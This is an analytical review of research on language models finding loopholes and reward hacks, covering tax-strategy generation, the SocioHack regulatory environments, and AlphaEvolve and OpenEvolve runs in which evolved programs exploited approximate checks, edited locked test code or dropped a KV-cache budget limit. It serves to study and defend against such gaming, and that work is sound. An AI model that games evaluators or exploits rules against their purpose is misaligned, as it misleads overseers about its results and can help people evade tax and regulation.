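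One of o1-preview's answers appeared to be new. It uses a fund that holds two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. Other investors then put in money, and the fund sells the winning bet later in the same tax year. If the taxpayer owns 90% at the first sale and 10% at the second, and each bet moves by 100, the taxpayer reports a loss of 90 and a gain of 10, although the fund has broken even. The expert gave this strategy the top grade, but the team's later article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), calls it "probably a loser in court" and likely subject to disclosure rules.

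The models were worse at rejecting bad schemes. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work, then asked the models whether it was still viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. When the models graded complete strategies, their grades had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's. An evolutionary search that used such a model as its fitness function would breed from many schemes that don't work. Newer models have replaced all of these, so current error rates may be lower.

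*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) found that even the strongest models it tested did not consistently exploit ambiguous tax wording. These results are hard to interpret because the models often inferred that the government wanted the taxpayer to pay less.

### Formal tax rules and automated translation

*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) also uses a formal simulation, but looks for loopholes without an audit score. It models a multinational company that earns fixed revenues from a patent in four countries. The search tries different ways to set up subsidiaries and license the patent, and scores each by profit after tax minus setup costs. Since the underlying business is the same every time, the profits should be nearly equal, so a large jump in profit suggests a loophole.

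The most profitable group of plans used two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times per plan, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other groups. The researchers then had a program learn rules that separate the high-profit plans from the rest. Its strongest rules described the core of a well-known avoidance scheme, the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it onward.

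The paper reports a sensitivity of 0.994 and a specificity of 0.670 for the learned rules, but these figures are consistent with its overall F1 score of 0.743 only if the two labels are swapped. In that case, the rules identified 67% of the high-profit plans and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others.

This comparison could expose iBOB even if no score sheet listed it, because the same hotel sale produces a gain of $79 in one version and none in another. But the comparison depends on a correct formal model of the law. Fratrič and colleagues say that translating legal rules into code is their greatest challenge, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt for the same reason that STEALTH's approach can scale.

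Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) made progress on part of this problem in *Law And Order*. Their system has a language model turn each box on a US tax form into a small function. It runs the functions on sample returns, compares every box with the expected value and has the model rewrite the functions that produced errors. With GPT-6, the resulting program of more than 10,000 lines filled in 51 unseen returns without an error. GPT-6 working directly from the instructions, with web search, got 66% of returns right. The repair method may matter less than the model, since GPT-6 also reached 100% with a simpler debugging method. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the simpler method (95%) than with the repair method (85%).

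Such a program could replace some of STEALTH's hand-written tax calculations, but forms are easier to translate than statutes and court decisions. The program would also supply only the deductible loss in the fitness function. A return that reports iBOB as Jones describes it could pass every arithmetic check and show no taxable gain, because no calculation on the form depends on whether FamilyTrust ever intended to pay.

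## Searching for loopholes in regulations that are patched as they are exploited

The auditors in STEALTH can only move points between events that the programmers have listed. In SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory environments, a language model writes a new rule after each successful exploit, and the search continues under the longer list. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack to test whether a model that pursues a high score will discover loopholes without being told to look for them. They use "societal hacking" to mean strategies that comply with the rules as written but defeat their purpose.

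### The environments and the loop

Thirty-two of the environments, the Historical set, come from real rules that people exploited and authorities later amended. They include a US rule on share trading by company insiders, the conditions of airline tickets and the law on drug patents. The researchers rebuilt the earlier version of each rule and kept the amendments as an answer key. A search rediscovers a historical loophole when it produces a strategy that exploits the gap an amendment closed.

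The other 40 environments contain planted loopholes. GPT-5.1 wrote 20 of these environments, the Synthetic set, from a list of ten loophole types, and human annotators checked and refined them. In one type, an organisation manipulates the count that determines its funding, as when a school removes weak students to raise its graduation rate. In another, a firm lowers its measured violation but not its true violation by improving only the documents that inspectors read. The 20 Fictional environments move the same loopholes to invented worlds, where knowledge of real institutions is less useful.

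The searching model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sees the rules, a table of points for different outcomes and the current patches. It doesn't see the list of possible actions or the description of their effects. One iteration works as follows:

1. The model writes six strategies in ordinary language.
2. Any strategy that is malformed or breaches a current patch gets a reward of zero.
3. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It translates each remaining strategy into actions from the hidden list, estimates their effects and adds up the points.
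4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the searching model's internal parameters to make the better-rewarded strategies more likely.
5. Gemini writes a patch against each successful exploit, and the next prompt includes it.

Step 4 uses the ranking of the strategies, not their points. Suppose the best score so far is 100. One of six new strategies breaches a patch, and the others score 40, 90, 100, 130 and 160. Each of those five gets a rank score from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, plus 1 if it beats the previous best or 0.5 if it doesn't. With evenly spaced ranks, their rewards are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.75 and 2, and the strategy that breached a patch gets 0. The average over all six is 1, so training favours the strategies that scored 130 and 160 and most strongly discourages the one that breached a patch.

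No gain can make up for breaching a patch, so the designer does not need to choose a penalty weight for breaches. The table of points, by contrast, deducts points for listed bad outcomes, and a large enough gain can outweigh those deductions.

### Reinforcement learning and EvoPrompt as loophole searchers

For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that doesn't change the model's parameters. They adapted the method from *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which finds better prompts for tasks such as classification and summarisation. Their version evolves a population of strategies instead. The program picks two parents with probability proportional to fitness, a language model combines them and alters the result, and the highest-scoring strategies survive.

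Two simpler methods served as further baselines. One writes all its strategies in a single pass without feedback. The other prompts an unchanging model again and again with the growing list of patches. Every method could try 60 strategies per environment. These are the results on the Historical set:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Specificity | Feasibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 2.59 | 2.80 | 1.93 |
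| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 78.73% | 2.15 | 1.91 | 2.95 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 2.58 | 2.78 | 1.93 |
| Single pass | 53.75% | 84.34% | – | – | – |

Recall is the share of historical amendments for which the method found a matching strategy. Precision is the share of the method's recorded strategies that match an amendment. The last three columns are Gemini's ratings on a scale from 1 to 4. The recall percentages are consistent with a total of 320 amendments, ten per environment. If that is the total, reinforcement learning matched 196 and EvoPrompt 171.

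EvoPrompt did no better than the single pass, which would have matched 172, and its precision was lower. Breeding from high scorers therefore added little on these rules. Reinforcement learning had an advantage only on the Historical set. EvoPrompt's recall was about the same as reinforcement learning's on the Synthetic set (52.4% against 52.0%) and higher on the Fictional set (59.5% against 52.1%), where the single pass did best with 60.6%.

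Liu and colleagues attribute EvoPrompt's high severity ratings to implausible strategies with invented institutional details. They infer this from the low ratings for specificity and feasibility, but they report no separate count of inventions, and their human checks didn't cover these ratings. On the Synthetic set, the difference in feasibility was small, 2.13 against 2.22. The explanation is still plausible, because an evolutionary search would breed from an invented exemption if the simulator awarded points for it. But reinforcement learning used the same simulator, so a simulator that rewards inventions can't be the whole explanation.

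The way EvoPrompt handled patches may also have held it back. The published pseudocode scores each new strategy under the current patches but has no step for rescoring old ones. If the program worked that way, an early exploit would keep its high score after a patch banned it, and would keep serving as a parent for strategies that the patch rejects. A designer who adds rules during an evolutionary search should rescore the parent pool each time.

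High recall can come from just a few separate discoveries. The first strategy that reinforcement learning found in each environment matched 44% of the amendments on average. In the airline environment, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments because it combined gaps in how fares depend on routes with ways to avoid the airline's checks.

The searching model may also have read about these loopholes during its original training. The single pass found more than half of them without feedback, so feedback and training can account for only the 24 or so additional matches. In the drug-patent environment, the patches appeared in the same order as the real reforms: a 2003 statute, a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and then proposals that Congress had not enacted by 2026. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the search can anticipate reform, though they call it a tendency rather than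 a guarantee. But these reforms and proposals are all public, so the model could have recalled them.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked language models for tax strategies directly. When Liu and colleagues asked a model outright to hack the system, it often refused, but it almost never did when asked to earn a high score. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, calls the high scores "totally unsurprising", because he regards the tasks as tests of capability with some moral ambiguity added. The prompts set a high score as the goal, so the results show what the model can find under that goal but are little evidence of what it would do if told to respect the purpose of a rule.

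### Multiplying the penalties by up to 20

To test whether heavier penalties would suppress the exploits, Liu and colleagues varied the deductions in the table of points. Their appendix quotes four entries from a social-media environment. A user earns 1 point per 1,000 views and 20 points for content that reaches its audience, and loses 10 points if the platform removes the content and 100 if it suspends the account. The researchers multiplied only the deductions by a coefficient λ, set to 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20. When λ is 20, a suspended user loses 2,000 points. The simulator scored strategies with the altered table, while the available actions, their effects and the narrative in the prompt stayed the same.

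The sweep covered all 32 Historical environments. Larger values of λ delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed largely flat as λ rose from 0 to 20. At λ = 20, the model still found most of the historical loopholes.

To see how this could happen with these entries, suppose ordinary posting brings 80,000 views, for a score of 100. One exploit brings 500,000 views but gets the account suspended. A second exploit brings as many views through a gap in the platform's rules and triggers no deduction.

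| λ | Ordinary posting | Exploit that leads to suspension | Exploit without a deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 520 | 520 |
| 1 | 100 | 420 | 520 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 520 |
| 20 | 100 | −1,480 | 520 |

Ordinary posting scores higher than the first exploit once λ exceeds 4.2, the weight threshold for this pair. It never outscores the second exploit, which, like candidate D, has a measured violation of zero. A higher λ would then delay discovery by eliminating the exploits that incur deductions, so the search would need more attempts to find one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the strategies found at λ = 20 avoided every deduction, so this explanation is untested.

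The ranking step in the reward may have contributed to the flat result. If all six strategies in a batch incur similar deductions, multiplying those deductions by 20 leaves their order much the same, so the model receives similar rewards. The sweep also did not change the treatment of patches, since a breach earned zero at every setting. It therefore tested the weight of the original penalties while patches were closing off known exploits.

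Recall counts a loophole once the search has found it, even if the model never uses it again, so it can't show whether heavier penalties made exploits rarer or changed which strategy won at the end. A designer who sets a penalty weight usually cares most about the winning strategy, and the sweep provides only indirect evidence of how the weight affects it.

All these runs used reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the sweep with EvoPrompt, so applying the result to evolutionary search is an inference. A strategy that incurs no deduction has the same score at any λ, whatever the search method, so that part of the inference is safe. The effect on discovery could differ. EvoPrompt chooses parents in proportion to their scores, so a change in λ can alter their chances even when their ranking stays the same. It also can't store what it learns in the model's parameters, and a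 delay might cause it to miss more discoveries within a budget of 60 strategies.

### Runs of 100 iterations

The standard runs lasted ten iterations. To see what happens when patches accumulate, Liu and colleagues extended reinforcement learning to 100 iterations in five Historical environments:

| Environment | Distinct loopholes found | Patches at the end | Iteration with the best score | Pass rate in the last iteration | Recall |
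|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The number of loopholes kept growing through the run, although the best scores in three of the environments came within about the first dozen iterations. Many later strategies scored poorly, but Liu and colleagues report that they used the same exploit, reworded to fit the patches. This happened in the drug-patent and credit-card environments. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the patches, many of which restricted the visible source of points but left the underlying mechanism open.

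The delivery firm could make the same mistake. Suppose it responds to the plan with the 15:00 to 09:00 shift by banning shifts that run past midnight. The next plan ends the shift at 23:55 and starts another at 00:05, which satisfies the patch but leaves the driver just as tired. The firm could then require an hour's break at midnight, and the search would adjust the plan again. A limit on driving hours since the last full night's rest would address the driver's tiredness directly and rule out all of these plans.

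The pass rates complicate the claim that patching fails. In the last iteration, no strategies passed in four of the five environments, and 17% passed in the fifth, the airline environment. By then, the patches and other checks were apparently rejecting nearly everything the model wrote. The late strategies therefore show that an exploit can remain in the text of a plan, but not that it still worked. Liu and colleagues give examples of this pattern but don't count how often it occurred.

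A pass rate of zero could also mean that the patches had become too strict. The experiment did not test whether an honest strategy could still pass. One of the human checks found a recorded strategy that only removed pre-ticked consent boxes, as the real amendment required. If the loop wrote a patch against that strategy, the patch banned lawful conduct.

Exploits found by reinforcement learning were harder to eliminate than EvoPrompt's. In a separate test, the researchers pooled the strategies from all methods and, in each of five rounds, closed the most common loophole among the surviving strategies. EvoPrompt's strategies were eliminated sooner, although each of its loopholes needed about as many patches as those found by reinforcement learning. Many of its apparently different strategies seem to have shared a weakness. Because the procedure closes the most common loophole first, it puts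 any method that produces repetitive strategies at a disadvantage.

The skill models learned through reinforcement learning also transferred to other rules. A model trained only on the Historical set had over 15 points higher recall on both planted sets than models trained on those sets. EvoPrompt, by contrast, leaves its language model unchanged, so anything such a search discovers stays in the population of strategies and is lost if the designer deletes it.

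### How far the simulator and the judge can be trusted

Gemini 3 Flash simulated the outcomes, wrote the patches and decided which strategies matched an amendment. If it misinterpreted a rule, the same error could affect the reward, the patch and the final result.

Human annotators checked two of these steps. Gemini's decision on whether a strategy matched an amendment agreed with the humans' final label for 93 of 100 pairs. The two annotators had initially agreed with each other on only 83. In the second check, annotators judged how the simulator had translated strategies into actions, and accepted the translation in 90% of 128 judgements. The figure was 86% when the simulator had recorded at least one action. Neither check covered the effects that the simulator attributes to those actions, or whether a real agency, airline or court would respond in the same way.

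Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model was exploiting the simulator's preferences rather than the rules. They showed it 441 pairs of plans, one of which had earned points and one of which hadn't, and asked which would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, little better than chance, and tended to choose whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the exploits target the rules. This evidence is weak, because a search can exploit an evaluator without being able to predict it, as Charles Ofria's digital organisms did when they evaded his filter.

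The answer key is also incomplete because it lists only the loopholes that authorities noticed and closed. A strategy that matches no amendment may therefore be a new loophole, or it may not work. Liu and colleagues count such strategies as novel. On the Historical set, novel strategies made up 12.8% of the distinct strategies from reinforcement learning and 10.9% of those from EvoPrompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that novel strategies still need to be checked for feasibility, and that their results are evidence for a mechanism rather than a measurement of economic damage.

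A simulation of this type leaves out courts, which is a particularly important omission. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to search German law and report finding a substantial number of vulnerabilities that, to their knowledge, were previously unrecorded. They say that courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation. A simulator that follows a fixed description of the rules may therefore reward a plan that a judge would reject for defeating the purpose of the law. The researchers worry that cheap legal reasoning could uncover far more such plans than legal systems now face.

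### Testing patches before adopting them

Liu and colleagues tested preliminary defences in the SocioHack study. In three environments, they tried several ways to restrain the training. The most effective one reduced the randomness of the model's writing and lowered recall from 0.70 to 0.57. When they asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. They didn't test formal verification of the rules, review by human experts or monitoring after deployment, and they caution that their negative results apply only to the defences they tried.

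Their loop also adopted patches without testing them against honest strategies. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a safeguard for automated tests of AI agents. One model looks for ways to pass a test without doing the task, a second patches the test to block each successful trick, and a third attempts the task honestly. The system keeps a patch only if the honest attempt still passes. This check is more reliable when the honest attempts vary. When the researchers replaced the third model with a single reference solution, the check missed a patch that blocked a legitimate programming function along with the real exploits.

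A patch can also leave a new gap. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in scoring rubrics that a language model writes for open-ended tasks such as clinical reports. An adversary writes a useless answer designed to score well, and the same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't lead by at least 0.20, the system revises the rubric, keeping only new criteria that favour the honest answer. It then attacks the revised rubric again and adopts it only if the exploit scores lower relative to the honest answer.

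Suppose the exploit scores 0.70 and the honest answer 0.50, and after the revision a new exploit scores 0.60 and the honest answer 0.65. The system adopts the revision because the exploit's lead has fallen from 0.20 to −0.05, even though the honest answer's lead of 0.05 is below the required 0.20. After at most two rounds of repair, the system uses the rubric in training, even if the adversary can still exploit it.

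Adding this adversary raised the smaller of two models' score on a medical benchmark by 2.7 points compared with a version that already improved its tasks and rubrics together. Dai and colleagues also classified 12,147 exploits. About a third contained false content that no criterion penalized, and another third depended on a loose reading of a criterion.

Their experiments train a model by reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well the same checks would work in an evolutionary search. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and a model that adapt to each other can settle on a better-disguised exploit. It recommends tying the process to preferences from outside the loop or keeping the adversary strong. The historical amendments in SocioHack could have provided such an outside check on the patches, but Liu and colleagues used them only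 to score the finished search.

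## Ignored penalties and exploited evaluators in AlphaEvolve

In SocioHack, a language model wrote a patch after every successful exploit, while AlphaEvolve users mostly patch by hand. They notice a suspiciously high score, work out what the winning program did, correct the evaluation and restart the search.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple working program and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Markers in the program show which blocks AlphaEvolve may rewrite. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to those blocks, and the evaluation function scores each new version. Google opened AlphaEvolve to some cloud customers in a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). It has been available to all Google Cloud customers since 9 July 2026, according to Beyer (2026).

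### Google's advice on ignored penalties

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an undated guidance page, uses the basic additive formula, Obj = Score − w*Penalty. It warns that the search may favor solutions that ignore the constraints if they give a higher objective value. It recommends first increasing the weight substantially and, if violations persist, adding an explicit instruction to the problem description, such as "Solutions violating constraint X are invalid regardless of score."

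The first remedy works once the weight w exceeds the threshold, which was 150 for candidates A, B and C. Google Cloud gives no figure for the weight and no method for choosing it. One could estimate the threshold from a short trial run and update the estimate during the main search, since the threshold can change.

The same page warns about scores with several parts, of the form Obj = w1\*S1 + w2\*S2 + w3\*S3. If S2 is easy to increase, the search may concentrate on it and neglect the other two. The page recommends lowering the weight of S2, which may take two or three trial runs to calibrate. A very heavy penalty can cause the same problem, because it is also one part of a sum. The search then concentrates on eliminating violations and neglects the task, as in the delivery plan that leaves every parcel at the depot. A user who raises the penalty weight substantially therefore needs trial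 runs too.

Adding a written instruction to the prompt doesn't change how the evaluator scores programs. Suppose the user adds the instruction but leaves the weight at 100, where B beats A by 110 to 100. A long AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of programs. If the model followed the instruction 99% of the time, 20,000 programs would still include 200 violators. If one of them resembled B, it would rank first and could appear in later prompts as a successful example, alongside the instruction under which it is invalid. The evaluator therefore has to enforce the instruction, for instance by ranking every detected violator below every compliant candidate.

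An instruction can, however, cover conduct that the evaluator doesn't measure, which no penalty weight can do. A delivery firm could instruct the model that nobody may drive through the night, and the model might then stop producing plans like candidate D, the undetected violator. But the evaluator can't confirm that the model has obeyed, and any version of D that does appear will still win.

Some evidence suggests that prompt wording affects the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found that expert advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. In one experiment, they told the system only that sets of a certain smaller size existed, and it came close to that size immediately and eventually reached it. But all such advice helped the model raise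 its score. An instruction to give up part of the score is a harder test, and Google Cloud reports no data on how often the model obeys one.

### Checks on the program and on the evaluation

Google Cloud also warns that a program may exploit the evaluation function, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data. Its recommended checks include searching the code for forbidden Python commands, such as `os`, which gives access to files, and `eval`, which runs text as code, and confirming that the code outside the marked blocks is unchanged. The second check would have caught the edit to locked test code in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, where OpenEvolve, an open-source engine similar to AlphaEvolve, did not enforce the markers.

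Another check runs the program twice on the same input and requires the same output, so that a program can't score well by luck. Suppose 1,000 programs are all worth 100 points, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5. The highest measured score will be about 116, and the search will breed from that program as if it were better than the rest. The check can also reject legitimate programs. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search programs, which get a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best construction. Two runs of such a program may stop at different points and return different results.

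Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which make the evaluation repeatable. But a fixed seed produces the same test cases every time, and Charles Ofria's digital organisms evaded his filter because his test inputs never changed. The guidance therefore tells users to validate the winners on held-out data, which played no part in the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) illustrates why. Its researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. On test data, the evolved probes improved on the starting program by less than the progress during the search had suggested.

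Held-out data can expose a program that fits only the cases used to evolve it, but not a fault in the measurement. If the delivery firm tests the winning plan on new days but still uses driving times from a map without traffic, the plan will pass again.

Google Cloud also advises users to be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably stored the answer. A stored answer would be useless to a delivery firm, which has different parcels every day, but in mathematics it may be what the user wants. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) explicitly allows fixed patterns as long as the checker is correct.

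The last recommendation is to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see. The model then can't read the formula to look for gaps, but the scores still give the search information about it. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on a problem about prime numbers, where it was given only the hint that a hidden evaluation function was related to number theory. The system identified the Möbius function, a standard tool in that field, as important. It scored 0.938, while the best known value was above 0.992.

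Hiding the scoring code can also make it harder to comply with its limits. In another experiment, the task was to stack blocks so they extend as far as possible over the edge of a table. The scoring code gave −1 to any unstable stack and allowed for a small rounding tolerance. The evolved program kept its stacks just inside the limit by subtracting exactly twice that tolerance. The model may have known the general solution to this famous problem, but it needed the code or its numbers to calculate the margin. A user who hides the scoring code should therefore still state the limits and tolerances in the problem description.

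### Reward hacks in a study of 11 mathematicians

Bäuerle and colleagues studied how mathematicians outside Google used AlphaEvolve. Bäuerle's team spent nine months developing an interface with internal specialists, then gave it to 11 faculty members and senior researchers from universities in the United States and Europe for three months. After a 45-minute introduction, participants chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry or probability. They created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 210 each. The researchers analysed interviews, messages in a shared channel and the experiment records.

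They describe reward hacking as a frequent failure but don't count the cases. One participant found that a program had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. If the score depends on how many points a construction contains, such a list could hold ten points and return a length of 1,000. In Python this takes only an ordinary class definition, so the program could pass both of Google Cloud's code checks. It could also pass the test for repeatable output by returning the same false length every time.

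An evaluator can prevent this by copying the items into a plain list and counting them itself. *RadonBench* goes further. Its evaluator accepts only arrays of whole numbers, checks their shape and makes sure that no point appears twice. It then recomputes every property that affects the score, so a program gains nothing by misreporting one.

The interface also included a critique agent, a language model that examined each setup before the search began. Its prompt listed patterns that had led to reward hacks in the AlphaEvolve team's earlier work. Users could also quickly test their program and evaluation function locally and look at the resulting scores and pictures. A full search can take days and thousands of requests to a language model, so finding a flaw beforehand saves a lot of money.

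Bäuerle and colleagues call the agent a valuable safety net and say it was effective at identifying common hacks. New hacks still often emerged during the search, as expected of a check based on known patterns. One participant said that when a search seemed to be doing well, it often turned out to be cheating. Participants learned to run a short exploratory experiment, examine the results and restart with a corrected evaluation. Some also asked for a second score alongside the main one, such as the best score among programs with no violations.

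The study had no comparison group without the critique agent, and the researchers acknowledge that their evidence for such tools is limited. They all work at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaEvolve. The participants faced no strict limits on computing costs. A customer who pays for each run may be less willing to restart a search several times, and so more likely to accept a hacked result.

### Exploited mathematical checks and their repairs

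Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited approximate checks of mathematical conditions and unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation. They don't say how many of the 67 problems this affected, but they describe several cases in enough detail to show what went wrong.

The first problem concerned a function f and a copy of it shifted by a distance t. The evaluator integrated the product of the two, found the smallest result for any t between 0 and 1, and divided it by the square of the integral of f. The aim was to make this ratio as large as possible. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and received an impossibly high score.

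The paper doesn't print the function, but a simple example shows the weakness. A computer estimates an integral by evaluating the function at a limited number of points. A tall, narrow spike between two of those points adds to the true integral but not to the estimate. If the estimate in the denominator misses a spike that the numerator includes, the ratio can become enormous. For this problem, unlike most legal or safety rules, mathematicians had already proved a limit. The true ratio can't exceed 0.411, so any higher score had to be wrong.

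Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions that are constant on intervals of a fixed width. This would close the gap because the evaluator could calculate the ratio exactly. The integral of a step function is the sum of its heights multiplied by the width. The integral of the product changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the width, so its smallest value must lie at one of those shifts. The team had not rerun the problem this way, but the same approach improved the known bounds on several related problems.

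A similar gap can appear when a function has to stay positive everywhere. Suppose the evaluator checks only whole numbers. The function (x − 2.5)² − 0.01 equals 0.24 at both 2 and 3, so it passes, but it is negative between 2.4 and 2.6. A penalty for negative values would be zero, whatever its weight. For one problem of this general type, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast check they call "leaky", which used rounded arithmetic, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

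For another problem, they used a coarse check during the search and a finer one on the finished constructions. This saves time, but if the finer check rejects the best construction, the search may already have spent most of its budget on descendants of an invalid program. Applying the finer check to each new record holder would catch the problem earlier and add little computation, because few programs set a record.

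### Overlap penalties in packing problems

Georgiev and colleagues also used penalties to guide the search rather than catch cheating. In one group of problems, AlphaEvolve had to fit several copies of a shape into the smallest possible larger copy. It did this by minimising the scale of the larger shape plus the total area of overlap between the smaller ones. This method improved the best known packings of 11 and 12 hexagons and of 11 cubes. They say they chose the penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement could contain overlapping shapes.

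A penalty based on area can't always guarantee this. The best packing of five squares with sides of 1 uses a larger square with a side of about 2.707. Four squares sit in the corners, and the fifth is turned by 45 degrees in the middle, so that each corner square touches it with a single corner. If the outer square shrinks by a small distance d, these corners push into the middle square, and the total overlap is 2d². With a weight w on the overlap, the score becomes

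2.707 − d + 2wd²

This is lowest at d = 1/(4w). At a weight of 1, as in the printed formula, the outer square shrinks by 0.25 and the score falls to about 2.582, so the overlapping arrangement beats the correct one. At a weight of 100, the square still shrinks by 0.0025. The penalty behaves like the quadratic one described earlier, because the overlap area falls to a quarter when a corner pushes in half as far. A designer who uses this penalty needs a separate exact check for overlaps at the end.

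The team's approach to kissing numbers avoids this trade-off. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The researchers fixed the number of spheres in advance. If two spheres of radius 1 had centres less than 2 apart, the penalty was the shortfall, and the score consisted only of the sum of these penalties. The score had no other term that an overlap could improve, so the researchers did not have to choose a penalty weight. When the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, they could prove that an exact solution existed nearby. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593.

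The delivery firm could do the same by fixing the number of parcels at 390 and having the search minimise excess driving hours. If the search finds a plan with no excess, the firm can try 391. A plan can then no longer improve its score through a measured violation, but the firm must run a new search for each target, and the search can still exploit any error in how the evaluator measures hours.

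### More feasible solutions for power grids

AlphaEvolve has also helped to produce solutions that obey their constraints more often. In a May 2026 update, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team reports a result on AC optimal power flow, the problem of running an electricity grid cheaply while meeting demand and respecting equipment limits. Google had trained a graph neural network, a model suited to data about connected points, to propose solutions. With AlphaEvolve's help, the share of feasible solutions rose from 14% to over 88%, which reduced the need for resource-intensive further processing.

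The update doesn't describe how the constraints entered the score. The evaluator may have subtracted a penalty for each violation or used the share of feasible solutions as the score. The result therefore isn't evidence for a particular penalty weight, or even for penalties in general. The update also omits the size of the grids, the tolerance for small violations and any effect on running costs. Because up to 12% of the solutions remained infeasible, an operator would still have to check each one before using it.

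Power-grid constraints are well suited to automated search because a program can put a proposed solution into the physical equations and calculate how far it exceeds each limit. The measured violation should be close to the true one if the grid data are correct. But if the data overstate a line's capacity, a solution that overloads the line can count as feasible.

### Missing evidence on penalty weights

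No published experiment appears to vary the penalty weight in an LLM-driven evolutionary search while keeping everything else the same. The Lark study compared its length penalty only with no penalty, and SocioHack varied its deductions only under reinforcement learning. Google Cloud's advice to substantially increase the weight fits the theory, but the page cites no tests.

There is slightly more evidence on the form of a penalty. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. They used a continuous score based on distances, rather than the more obvious method of counting the touching cylinders and giving minus infinity to any illegal arrangement. They say the continuous score made the search faster and more successful, but give no figures for the comparison. Their account agrees with the older finding that graded penalties guide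 a search better than outright rejection.

Researchers could afford to test different penalty weights on a simple problem. Georgiev and colleagues ran the same problem 170 times to study the effect of parallel computing, and with their cheapest language model they beat the best published bound for a few dollars. Testing six weights with 20 runs each would take 120 runs. The task would need a rule whose violations researchers can calculate exactly and an evaluator that detects only some of them. They could then see whether a higher weight produces more compliant winners or only more winners whose violations the evaluator misses.

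## Evolved programs that broke rules the evaluator did not check

Some rules are easy to measure but have no effect because the evaluator never checks them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports on a search with an unchecked limit on how much text a language model may keep in memory. The programs in three separate runs exceeded the limit and received excellent scores.

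For each token it reads, a language model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them while writing its answer. With a long prompt, this store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. The researchers wanted a policy that discards most of the cache but keeps the tokens the answer will depend on. If the policy must discard 88% of a 4,096-token prompt, it can keep a budget of 491 tokens.

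The search used OpenEvolve, the open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve. Each candidate was a short Python program with two functions. One scored every token, for example by how much attention the model had paid to it, and the other returned the positions of the tokens to keep. The evaluator deleted the rest and tested the language model on part of RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks. On the whole benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scores 95.7 with its full cache, while the best policy in the paper scores 84.6 with 88% of the cache discarded, so a program that keeps every token can gain about 11 points.

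### Programs that kept every token

In four runs of 500 iterations each, the function that chose the tokens originally ended with this line, where k is the budget:

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

Suppose five tokens have scores of 3, 9, 1, 7 and 5, and k is 2. The `argpartition` command lists all five positions, with those of the two highest scores at the end. The slice `[-k:]` keeps only the last two. In two of the four runs, the language model deleted the slice, so the function returned every position.

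Both programs scored 95.6. The researchers found this suspiciously close to the score with a full cache, so they inspected the tokens and saw that the programs had discarded none. The evaluator had accepted each list of positions without comparing its length with the budget. The fault was a missing check, whereas in Feldt's aircraft simulator the force calculation overflowed. The measured violation was zero however many tokens a program kept, so no penalty weight would have helped.

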